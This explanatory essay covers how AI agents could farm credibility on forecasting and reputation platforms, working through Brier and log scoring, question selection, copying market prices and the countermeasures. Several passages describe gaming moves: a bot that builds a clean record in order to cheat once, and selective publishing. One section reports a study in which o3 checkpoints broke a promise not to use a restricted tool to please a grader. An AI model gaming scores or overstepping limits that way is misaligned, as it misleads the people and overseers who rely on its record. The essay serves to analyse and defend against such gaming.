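# How AI agents could farm credibility in reputation and track-record systems

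## What a track record shows and what it means to farm one

A reputation system collects information on a participant's past conduct and shows it to people deciding whether to trust that participant. Online marketplaces do this with seller ratings, and forecasting platforms do it with leaderboards. These systems draw on the participant's track record, which is the list of their past predictions, actions or statements and how they turned out. Credibility farming means building such a record to win more trust than one's skill or good faith warrants.

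Some people farm credibility by hand. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can do it more cheaply and for longer. An "operator" here is the person or organisation that controls one or more agents or accounts.

### Why people consult records

Someone who hires a translator for a language he cannot read has no way to judge the work before paying for it, and perhaps no way afterwards either, so he looks at what earlier customers thought. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents an economic model of markets where AI agents sell services and buyers, who cannot fully assess quality beforehand, rely on past conduct instead. A good record brings in more customers and bigger jobs, which gives its holder something to lose. The model separates how favourable a record is from how much evidence lies behind it. Two sellers with perfect averages,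 one from four sales and the other from four thousand, have the same score, but the longer record should attract more business.

Records do two jobs here, and it helps to keep them apart.

A track record can show skill only if an unskilled participant would have been unlikely to produce the same one. Someone guessing on ten questions with 50-50 odds would get them all right about once in a thousand attempts, so a perfect score is decent evidence of ability. Correctly predicting ten sunrises doesn't show skill, because everybody gets those right.

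A record can also deter misconduct, because its holder fears losing it. Suppose an account earns $2,000 a month, and after a scandal its operator would need six months to rebuild the trade under a new name. Stealing $5,000 from a customer would cost the operator $12,000 in lost income, so honesty is more profitable. If rebuilding took only two months, the lost income would fall to $4,000 and the theft would be profitable. The operator's competence and character are the same in both cases. As Gatta and colleagues stress, the deterrent depends on how quickly the operator can get back to earning.

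A track record is evidence of skill, and it also discourages cheating, because an owner who is caught can lose it. Farming can undermine the first function by producing a record without the skill it is supposed to show. It can undermine the second even when every entry is true, if the operator arranges things so that losing the record does them little harm. A harder test would expose an agent that lacks the skill, but it wouldn't stop a skilled agent whose operator plans to cheat.

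### How forecasts get their scores

This is easiest to see precisely in forecasting, where both the claims and the outcomes are numbers. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

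A proper scoring rule is a formula under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score is proper: a forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.25 from saying 90%. In general, someone who believes *p* and says *q* expects

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The term (*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), depends only on the question, so even a forecaster who knows the exact odds cannot avoid it. It falls from 0.25 on a toss-up to about 0.01 on an event that is 99% likely.

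Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster says 70% on a hundred occasions and about seventy of the events happen, the forecaster is calibrated at that level.

### Four bots

The definition of farming is easier to test on cases than in the abstract.

In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions for a $50,000 prize pool. The winner, GreeneiBot2, answered 288 of the questions. Its maker may well have wanted both the money and the reputation, but wanting a reputation isn't farming when the trust that follows matches the bot's skill.

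A bot that copies the crowd is harder to classify. It can score well without knowing anything about the question. Some platforms use a relative Brier score, which is the forecaster's own Brier score minus the average of the others' scores, so lower is better. Suppose two people put an event at 20% and 60%, and the bot submits their average, 40%. If the event happens, the two people score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the bot scores 0.36. If it does not happen, they average 0.20 and the bot scores 0.16. The bot finishes 0.04 ahead either way. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove that the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, because squared error curves upwards. One of them, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus at the time, judged that a newcomer who thoughtlessly repeated the community median could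 reach the site's top 100 within a few months.

Newer evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark on which the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and other forecasting sites, and entrants can see the crowd's price or probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, calculated that an entrant who submitted that number unchanged would score 70.93 on an index where answering 50% every time scores about 50. In August 2026, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard had scores of 70.93 or lower. The institute's baseline models scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it.

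Whether the copier is farming depends on what people trust it for. It gives readers a sensible number on a question that a market already covers. But if they take its rank as a sign of judgement and bring it a question no crowd has looked at, the answer may be close to a coin toss, and their trust in it for that use is unearned. Resemblance to market prices doesn't prove that a bot is copying, as Dominus points out, because a forecaster who reasons independently and well will often land near a good price.

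Now consider a bot that answers only near-certain questions. It states 99% on things that are 99% likely, and its average Brier score is about 0.01. A forecaster who knows the exact odds on a set of 60–40 questions averages 0.24. On a leaderboard of average scores the bot looks twenty-four times better. Every one of its forecasts is sincere and calibrated, and the excess trust comes entirely from the comparison. (A bot that publishes tide tables also answers only near-certain questions. It is not farming, because nobody takes its record as a reason to ask it about elections.)

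The last bot works honestly for a year so that it can cheat once. Its record is accurate and gives customers a correct impression of its skill, but they wrongly believe it is acting in good faith. The definition covers that false impression too.

### Farming that nobody intends

The words "in order to" in the definition should be read loosely, so that they don't require anyone to have a plan. They require only that the trust or the score shaped the record. This can happen in three ways, which Sempere and Lawsen describe for human forecasters.

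Some people farm a track record deliberately. A forecaster in the top 1% of the site CSET-Foretell openly remarked that, on a question about an antitrust suit against a large technology company, a yes would bring in a lot of points soon, while a no could come only years later. By then, the forecaster wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

Selection can produce the same result even when nobody is scheming. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a ten-question tournament 10,000 times. Some forecasters were skilled and reported honestly. Others were just as skilled but randomly moved their forecast on the question closest to 50% to either 0% or 100%. These gamblers reached the top five most often, and the honest experts reached it less often than even the lucky members of an unskilled group. Somebody who recruits from the top of such a table will mostly recruit gamblers, whatever the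 gamblers intended. Longer tournaments weaken the effect. An operator who launches fifty variants of a bot and keeps the one with the best score is selecting in the same way.

Then there is learning from a flawed score. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged each Brier score over the time that a question stayed open. Imagine an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks; if it does not, the question stays open for a year, though everyone can see by then that the answer is no. When the event happens, those two weeks make up the whole score. When it does not, they are 2 weeks out of 52. A forecaster who says *p* for the first two weeks and zero afterwards therefore expects

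0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²,

and this is lowest at a *p* of about 74%, for someone who believes 10%. The averaging has turned a proper rule into an improper one. On a real question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, the crowd's probabilities started too high and then sank, much as the formula would encourage. Sempere and Lawsen did not think that anyone was doing this on purpose. Forecasters look at their scores and treat them as feedback. One question is thin evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. The company behind the site told them that it already knew of the flaw and that its in-house platform used a proper rule.

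Developers make AI systems by having them learn from scores. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether a model trained this way comes to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers want. When the grader and the developers favour the same behaviour, that behaviour can't show which of them the model is trying to satisfy, so the researchers used invented documents to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership prefers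 honesty, and the other on documents with the roles reversed.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish. The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In coding tests, later versions also tended more, on average, to do what they had learned the grader rewards, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

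These graders are part of a training process, and the study didn't measure how a model behaves towards a public leaderboard. But a reputation score is also a kind of grader, so the result makes it credible that an agent could drift into farming one without instructions from its operator. The result also matters for using track records to keep models honest. A model that is honest because it believes honesty scores well will have a clean record only as long as it believes this. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that a good safety test result stops distinguishing sound models from those that will behave badly once nobody is grading them.

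### What AI changes

All four bots have human counterparts. What software changes is mostly the cost of being one.

With AI agents, each contribution costs little to produce. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots, all with the same prompt, to compare the language models behind them. The bots answered an average of 307 questions each, or about 20,000 forecasts from one operator in little more than three months. Metaculus did this openly, but another operator could give the accounts unrelated names at much the same running cost. These would be Sybil accounts, which look independent but have one controller.

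Automation also makes it easier to farm credibility slowly. In 2021 Sempere and Lawsen were not very worried about people who copy the median forecast all day, because they expected such people to get bored quickly. Boredom limited this behavior somewhat, but it doesn't affect a script. An operator can have a program do a year of honest work before a single theft and pay only its running expenses, whereas a person would have to spend a year doing the work.

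Some bots earn good records by forecasting well, so a good record alone doesn't show that a bot probably farmed it. In the spring tournament, a team of the ten best bots faced ten professional forecasters on 99 shared questions, and Metaculus hid the professionals' answers so that the bots could not copy them. The bots finished 1.25 points per question behind, a gap that chance could explain. A year earlier they had trailed by 20. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead was down to 0.26 points by that summer, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Professionals still took the top four individual places. The average bot is also much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 entrants trailed by 12 points.

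In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions a season, few enough that luck can considerably affect the rankings. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third. De Neufville, who works with the company behind that AI, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that in late August, with the summer season still under way, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

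The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar view in July. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputed it in *Not So Fast*. In a small sample of client work, the company had not found language models equal to its superforecasters. It also has a fair complaint about the benchmark, whose human scores date from a single round in July 2024.

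Even on the sceptical reading, the best bots are now close enough to professionals that a bot with a strong record may have earned it. In 2024, when the bot team trailed by about ten points, a professional's score was enough to make a bot suspicious. Now anyone who suspects farming has to look at how the bot got its record.

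## Choosing easy questions

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can expect their best score on each question they answer by reporting the probability they actually believe. But the rule doesn't govern which questions they answer, and that choice can affect their average score much more than skill can.

Two forecasters both know the exact odds of the events they forecast. The first answers a hundred questions about events that each have a 2% chance, and says 2% every time. On average, two of the events happen, with a penalty of 0.98² = 0.9604 each, and the other 98 have a penalty of 0.02² = 0.0004 each, so the expected Brier score is 0.0196. The second answers a hundred questions about events that each have a 40% chance, and says 40% every time. About forty happen, with a penalty of 0.36 each, and about sixty don't, with a penalty of 0.16 each, so the expected score is 0.24. That is about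 twelve times the first forecaster's score, even though no one could have a better expected score on either set of questions.

A forecaster can get most of this benefit without giving up hard questions. Adding nine hundred 2% questions to the hundred at 40% lowers the average score from 0.24 to about 0.042.

People compare scores from different question sets even when nobody is farming credibility. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compares a Brier score of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3 with scores of 0.149 and 0.121 from two earlier studies, each with its own questions. The paper acknowledges that the scores aren't directly comparable because the questions differ in difficulty, and offers them as a rough guide. But o3's score differs from each of the others by about 0.014, while the choice of questions alone produced a gap of 0.22 in the example above.

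### Which questions to skip

Sempere and Lawsen state this as a theorem. If a forecaster has an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), with *p* below one half, and wants to lower it, they should skip every question whose probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even when they know that probability exactly.

To prove this, let *q* be the chance of the event, and suppose first that it lies between *p* and one half. Because the rule is proper, the forecaster does best by reporting *q*, which leaves only the unavoidable part of the expected score, *q*(1 − *q*).

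The quantity *x*(1 − *x*) rises from *x* = 0 to *x* = ½. Since *q* is larger than *p*, *q*(1 − *q*) is larger than *p*(1 − *p*), so the new question has a worse expected score than the existing average and would raise it. If *q* is above one half, the same argument applies with 1 − *q*, the chance that the event does not happen, in place of *q*.

A forecaster with an average of 0.09, for example, has a *p* of 10% and should avoid everything between 10% and 90%. Sempere and Lawsen show that any forecast between 30% and 70% will worsen this forecaster's average whatever happens, because the square root of 0.09 is 0.3. A forecast of 35% scores 0.1225 at best.

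The advice also becomes stricter as the forecaster follows it. Each question that passes the test has an expected score below the forecaster's current average, so answering it tends to lower the average and widen the range of questions to avoid. Once the average reaches 0.0475, the advice is to skip every question to which the forecaster assigns a probability between 5% and 95%.

Forecasters can have innocent reasons for being selective about questions. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments produced the first superforecasters, advises people to work on questions where effort is likely to help, which is a sensible way to use limited time. But the resulting average score misleads readers who take it as a measure of the forecaster's judgement on questions the forecaster would have declined.

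### Points that add up

If a platform adds up points instead of averaging them, the incentive reverses, and forecasters gain by answering every question with a positive expected score, including those on which they have nothing to contribute.

Metaculus ranked people by a points total until late 2023. Forecasters generally lost points only when they were both wrong and confident, so Sempere and Lawsen thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community median. They also found that at least one of the top ten had been less accurate per question than the community forecast. Copying also made the community median slower to update, because people who copy it on hundreds of questions seldom come back to revise their forecasts.

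Metaculus now uses two scores, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formulas. Both depend on *p*, the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that actually occurred. On a yes-or-no question,

baseline score = 100 × (log₂ *p* + 1).

This compares the forecaster with a coin flip. Saying 50% earns nothing, and certainty in the right answer would earn 100. The peer score compares the forecaster with everybody else on the question:

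peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − the average of ln *pᵢ*),

where the *pᵢ* are the probabilities that the other forecasters gave to the same outcome.

A forecast of 99% on an event that is 99% likely gets a baseline score of about +98.6 if the event happens and about −564 if it doesn't. The expected score is 0.99 × 98.6 − 0.01 × 564, or about +92. The average baseline score on yes-or-no questions up to November 2023 was +13, and a forecaster who knows the exact odds on a 60–40 question expects only about +3. One near-certain question therefore has about the same expected score as thirty 60–40 questions forecast at the exact odds. The peer score removes this advantage. If everyone forecasts 99%, everyone gets zero, whether or not the event happens.

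These figures assume that the forecast is in place the whole time the question is open. Metaculus averages scores over that time and counts the period before someone's first forecast as zero, so a bot that forecasts only in the last tenth, when the answer is obvious, earns about a tenth of the points.

However, the peer score does not stop copying. In the earlier example, two people put an event at 20% and 60%, and the bot submits 40%. The bot's peer score is about +14 if the event happens and +6 if it does not, because the curve of the logarithm favours the average forecast, as the curve of the Brier score does.

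### How Metaculus rebuilt its rankings

Metaculus's new "Baseline Accuracy" leaderboard still ranks people by a sum, their total baseline score, which rewards answering a lot of questions. Its new "Peer Accuracy" leaderboard uses average peer score and is meant for people who study a few questions closely.

When Metaculus ranked its users by plain average peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. Among many users, some will probably get lucky over a few questions, but luck cancels out over a longer record. The staff then required at least 30 questions, and all the winners had answered between 30 and 40. Wherever the staff moved the threshold, the top places went to people just above it. The threshold also excluded anyone even one question short.

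The remedy was to fill short records with zeros. Anyone with fewer than 40 questions gets enough imaginary ones, each with a peer score of zero, to bring the total to 40. In effect, Metaculus divides the sum of peer scores by 40 or by the number of questions answered, whichever is larger. Three invented forecasters show the difference:

| Questions answered | Plain average | With a threshold of 30 | With zeros up to 40 |
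|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +60 | excluded | +6 |
| 32 | +25 | +25 | +20 |
| 150 | +22 | +22 | +22 |

Each method ranks a different person first. The lucky newcomer keeps a tenth of their original score, while the forecaster with 32 questions loses a fifth of theirs for being eight short of 40.

This fixes the problem of short records, but forecasters still have a reason to be choosy. Up to the fortieth question, the ranking behaves like a sum, so any question with a positive expected peer score helps. From the forty-first, it behaves like an average, so a question helps only if the forecaster expects to beat their own average. Metaculus acknowledges that strategic users may avoid some questions. It gives the example of a forecaster who has averaged +20 over 40 questions, then joins another halfway through and does equally well from then on. Because the first half counts as zero, the new question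 scores +10 and the average falls to about +19.8. For a later version, Metaculus has considered weighting questions by how long the forecast stood, which would keep this forecaster at +20 but make the scoring slightly more complex.

### Gregory Lewis on Good Judgment Open

*Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* (Lewis, 2020) reviewed the measures available on Good Judgment Open, where Lewis was a forecaster, and found that each reflected something besides judgement.

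Good Judgment Open's leaderboards for sets of questions ranked people by how far they beat the crowd. The site scored each day separately and carried old forecasts forward until their owner changed them. Anyone who usually beat the crowd could therefore climb by answering every question on the day it opened, which takes more diligence than insight. A forecaster who watched the news and updated two days before the others also gained on them without having foreseen anything. Lewis thought these habits affected the raw Brier score less, but that score was extremely vulnerable to easy questions, since a forecaster could approach a perfect zero by putting 100% on "no" the day before a question closed.

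A person with a job will not check two hundred questions each morning, but a script can do it hourly.

Good Judgment Open also published a "par score", the median performance of other people's forecasts on the same questions over the same periods. Lewis trusted it to show whether someone was better than the typical forecaster, but not by how much, because the margin depends on which questions the forecaster chooses. In his experience, political questions drew weaker forecasters than technical ones, where people built volatility models. Two equally good forecasters could therefore have quite different margins if they preferred different topics.

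On questions about rare events, even a forecaster who is right gains little over the crowd. If the crowd says 2% and the correct figure is 8%, the better forecaster expects to gain 0.06² = 0.0036 per question and will score worse than the crowd 92% of the time. Sempere and Lawsen make the same point with a crowd at 5% and a forecaster who knows for certain that the event will not happen. Saying so gains only 0.0025, whereas good forecasters beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average. A forecaster protecting that average should therefore skip the question, and the public doesn't learn that the event will not happen.

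When people are compared with the crowd, a farmer would choose questions the crowd has answered carelessly rather than questions with an obvious answer. Lewis saw some good in this, because it directs effort to where the consensus is poor. He had no general solution, and suggested treating the numbers as indicators and using some common sense.

### Predicting that nothing will change

A forecaster can also build a good record by always betting on the status quo, because most things that could happen in a given month don't. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or similar catastrophe each year. One happens every fifty years on average, and until it does, forecasters who say 2% have a worse record than those who say roughly zero. The chance of ten years in a row without a catastrophe is 82%, so after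 a decade the forecasters who say roughly zero are probably still ahead.

The Brier score hardly corrects this even when the catastrophe comes. Over fifty years with one pandemic, someone who always said 2% averages 0.0196, and someone who always said zero averages 0.0200. A logarithmic score penalizes the mistake much more. Metaculus doesn't accept forecasts below 0.1%, and a forecaster who stays at that limit scores about 2.8 baseline points more than the 2% forecaster in each quiet year. In the year of the pandemic they score about 432 fewer, which would take more than 150 quiet years to make up. Lewis compares the strategy to picking up small change in front of a steamroller. The penalty comes only with the event, so the record looks excellent if it ends before then.

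A large number of unrelated questions would expose an agent that always confidently forecasts "no change". Out of a thousand events with a 2% chance, about twenty should happen, and each would bring a large penalty. But many questions are not independent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a shock such as COVID-19 is likely to affect virtually every question with real-world relevance. A thousand correct forecasts of "no change" from one quiet year may therefore amount to only a few independent tests.

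Models left to themselves seem to err in the opposite direction. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models about the future of simulated cities in an open-source version of the game SimCity. They replayed each city a thousand times from the same moment with different random seeds, and took the share of replays in which an event occurred as its true chance. On 940 questions where this was 5% or less, the true chance averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. None of the models did better than answering 5% every time, so a program that did this would finish above all 24 on a leaderboard made up of such questions. The comparison favors the constant answer, however, because choosing 5% requires knowing that the events are rare, and the researchers mostly ran the models with little reasoning.

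### Subtracting the difficulty

A direct remedy is to measure how hard each question was and take that off the score. ForecastBench, the benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, has done this since October 2025. Its adjusted score on a question, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets it out, is

Brier score − *γ* + the average of *γ*,

where *γ* is the question's difficulty. For questions taken from prediction markets, *γ* is the squared error of the market price. The two forecasters at the start of this section would now tie. If the market also said 2% on the easy questions and 40% on the hard ones, each forecaster's Brier score equals *γ* on every question, and both end up with the same average.

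A program generates the benchmark's other questions from economic, conflict and other statistics, so they have no market. The benchmark estimates their difficulty from the entrants' scores, by fitting each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question. Dominus reports that in simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

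Subtracting the market's error also gives almost no credit for copying the market's forecast, a problem that had already arisen. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 outperformed all other models on market questions, including several newer ones. Its prompt had included the market's forecasts. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. When Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price in August 2026, 442 were significantly worse. After a correction for running so many tests, none was significantly better, though one AI system and the superforecasters' median came close.

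*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends going further by giving every entrant the crowd's forecast and scoring only what they add to it. Most current entrants would fail this test.

The adjustment needs a market price or many entrants on every question. It also assumes that if the market's error is 0.10 larger on one question than on another, everyone else's error will be 0.10 larger too. Dominus estimates that the average entrant's error rises by only about 0.067, so the formula gives too much credit on hard questions. The average entrant's result relative to the market differs by 0.035 between questions where the market price is near 0% or 100% and those where it is close to 50%. This difference is twice the superforecasters' margin over the market. Entrants on ForecastBench can't exploit this because the organisers set the questions. On a site where people choose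 their own questions, the best strategy under this formula would be to look for uncertain ones.

The method is also weaker when two forecasters have no questions in common. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters have none, so Bastani and colleagues say the comparison between the two is extrapolated entirely through other models that share questions with each. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, calls the method a serious attempt but objects that it is not a head-to-head contest. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would help for a while.

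Simulation makes estimating unnecessary. Since Lee and colleagues know the true chance *q*, they can score a forecast *f* by (*f* − *q*)² alone, leaving out the unavoidable part, *q*(1 − *q*). Some questions still reveal less than others. Any forecast from 0% to 5% on a 2% event scores below 0.001, so they use a logarithmic measure for rare events. Simulated cities can only show how well a model forecasts simulated cities, although the models' scores correlate closely (0.90) with their results on a Metaculus benchmark.

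### When an answer costs twelve cents

The simplest remedy is to make everyone answer the same questions, so that raw scores are comparable and nobody has to estimate difficulty. ForecastBench requires entrants to answer 95% of the questions and fills any gaps with a forecast of 50%. Entrants gain nothing by skipping, because 50% is what an honest forecaster would say on a true toss-up, and on a question with an obvious answer it incurs a Brier penalty of 0.25.

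A compulsory question set demands a lot of time from people. It shuts out the epidemiologist who has excellent judgement on forty questions a year but no time for the other four hundred. The burden on agents is small. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that running a system that searches the web before answering cost about $250 for five passes over 400 questions, or roughly twelve cents a forecast, and took one to three hours in total. Cost is therefore not a good reason for an agent's operator to submit only a selection of forecasts.

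Several other defences are weaker against an agent that can answer questions cheaply. Answering Metaculus' forty questions would cost such an agent about $5. More worryingly, the agent can forecast everything in private and publish only the forty questions on which it expects to beat the crowd by the most. Its average would reflect real skill on those forty, but a client could infer little from it about the agent's skill on a question the client chooses. A required set of questions prevents this because the organiser chooses them.

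Ranking by total score also favours agents. Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by their total peer score, with zero for each unanswered question, and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of that total. A specialist who averages +20 on 40 questions has 800 points. An agent that averages +3 on 300 questions has 900, and takes the larger prize for about $40 of computing. The agent may well deserve the money, since 300 slightly better forecasts are useful, but its higher rank is little help in deciding which of them to consult on a single hard question.

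Even when everyone must answer the same questions, forecasters can gain by misreporting their beliefs if only the top scorer wins a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) considers two forecasters, one who thinks an event is 80% likely and one who thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. If they report 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think is 80% likely. The paper proves that a contest can't make honesty strictly best for every forecaster unless it picks its winner partly by chance.

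Copying needs a separate countermeasure. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast when a question opens, by default for two or three days and in some tournaments for weeks. It can make this period count for half or all of a forecaster's coverage, which measures how long their forecasts stood. It can also compute a "spot score" from the forecast a user has in place when the crowd's forecast appears. Until then, readers have to wait to see the crowd's forecast, and forecasters can't learn from one another.

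Hiding the number works only if agents can't find it elsewhere. If a prediction market has the same question open, an agent with web search can look up the price, and Bastani and colleagues expect more capable models to do this without being told to. Organisers who want to test independent judgement therefore need questions that no market is trading yet. Language models can now do much of the work of writing and checking these questions, and the organiser can then give every entrant the same new set.

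## Hedged forecasts and calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who cannot choose the questions can still protect a record by hedging the answers. One way is to use wording so vague that almost any outcome fits it. In a Good Judgment article shared online as *vague verbiage in forecasting*, Philip Tetlock gives the example of confidently forecasting that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow. The forecast isn't wrong if they don't, because "may" also allows for "may not". The other way is to give a number close to the base rate, which is how often such events generally happen. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is making a definite and correct claim.

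Readers should be suspicious of a record full of forecasts that something "may" happen, because nobody can score them without first deciding what "may" means. But a record of base-rate forecasts can look flawless.

### Three rain forecasters

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. Ann forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Ben forecasts 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest. It rains on 90% of the days when he says 90% and on 10% of the days when he says 10%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

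Their Brier scores are far apart, at 0.21 for Ann and 0.09 for Ben. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts that explain the gap:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error and resolution are both calculated by grouping days with the same forecast. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's forecast and how often it rained in that group, averaged over all days. Resolution is the squared gap between how often it rained in the group and the base rate, averaged the same way. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It depends only on the questions, which is one reason *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares two models only on the prediction-market questions that both answered.

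Ann has a single group, and it rains in that group as often as it does overall, so her resolution is zero. Ben's resolution is ¼ × 0.6² + ¾ × 0.2² = 0.12. Carol sorts the days as Ben does but is too timid, saying 70% where he says 90% and 30% where he says 10%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (always 30%) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
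| Ben (90% or 10%) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Carol (70% or 30%) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Carol is the only one of the three with a calibration problem, but she is still much more useful than Ann, and her customers can fix the problem themselves. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution. Anyone who has seen enough of Carol's record can read her 70% as 90%. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, prove that this works in real time. If a user replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast, then in the long run the Brier score falls by at least the calibration error, whatever the weather. No such correction can make Ann's forecasts useful, because they don't distinguish one day from another. So an operator who advertises an agent with only a calibration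 chart omits the part of the score that shows skill.

A raw Brier score can look excellent just because the questions were easy, so it helps to compare it with the score of a constant forecast. In *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a model that predicts whether a new word will appear in a given community in a given year scores 0.067. The answer was yes in 90.2% of cases, so a program that always forecast 90.2% would have scored 0.088.

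Measures of a language model's confidence can also have similar calibration but different resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence, the consistency of its behaviour, and signals inside the network. Their calibration errors were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to distinguish in this study, but consistency had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The comparison is a little rough because the pooled figures cover different questions for each measure.

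Resolution can also mislead when calculated over a mixture of questions. Suppose half of an agent's questions ask about coups, which happen 5% of the time, and half ask whether an incumbent will stay in office, which happens 95% of the time. An agent that answers 5% to every coup question and 95% to every incumbent question has a resolution of 0.45² ≈ 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.0475, even though it has no idea which countries will have coups. Its resolution is zero when calculated separately for each kind of question.

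Scoring against the market also corrects for this, because market prices already reflect how rare coups are. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses this method. Ann would get 0.09 − 0.21 = −0.12 on it if the market's score matched Ben's.

### Calibration by coin toss

Ann still has to know the base rate, and it has to stay the same. If the climate shifts and it starts to rain on half of all days, her 30% forecast is no longer calibrated. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing the base rate or assuming that it stays the same. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, meaning whatever produces the weather, and ask what a forecaster can guarantee in the worst case.

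A forecaster who follows a predictable rule cannot guarantee calibration. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives the standard example, in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Forecasts below 50% are then always too low and all others too high, so the calibration error is never less than 50 percentage points. A guarantee for all possible weather has to cover this case, even though real weather doesn't respond to forecasts.

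Randomising solves the problem, provided that Nature has to settle the weather before the forecaster makes the random draw. Pomatto, in the lecture slides *Calibration and Approachability*, sets out a simple version in which the forecaster may say only 25% or 75%. The test is coarse: it should rain on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days. The forecaster tracks two errors, the excess of rainy days after forecasts of 25% and the shortfall after forecasts of 75%. If there is no shortfall, the forecaster says 75%. If there is a shortfall but no excess, the forecaster says 25%. When both errors exist, the forecaster says 25% with probability

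shortfall ÷ (shortfall + excess)

and 75% otherwise.

Suppose that over 100 days the forecaster has said 25% on 60 days and 75% on the other 40. It rained on 36 of the 60 days, 6 more than half, and on 16 of the 40, 4 fewer than half. The next forecast is therefore 25% with probability 0.4 and 75% with probability 0.6. If it rains, there is a 40% chance that the excess grows by half a day and a 60% chance that the shortfall shrinks by half a day. Weighted by the size of each error, the expected harm is 0.4 × ½ × 6 = 1.2 and the expected gain is 0.6 × ½ × 4 = 1.2, so they cancel. If it stays dry, the excess shrinks or the shortfall grows, and the two amounts again cancel.

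Because of this balance, the expected sum of the two squared errors grows by at most a quarter per day. After 10,000 days it is at most 2,500, so each error is typically no more than about 50 days, or half a per cent of the record. The same method gives finer calibration when more forecasts are permitted. In general, the error rate shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts made, and Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that this rate is tight for randomised strategies.

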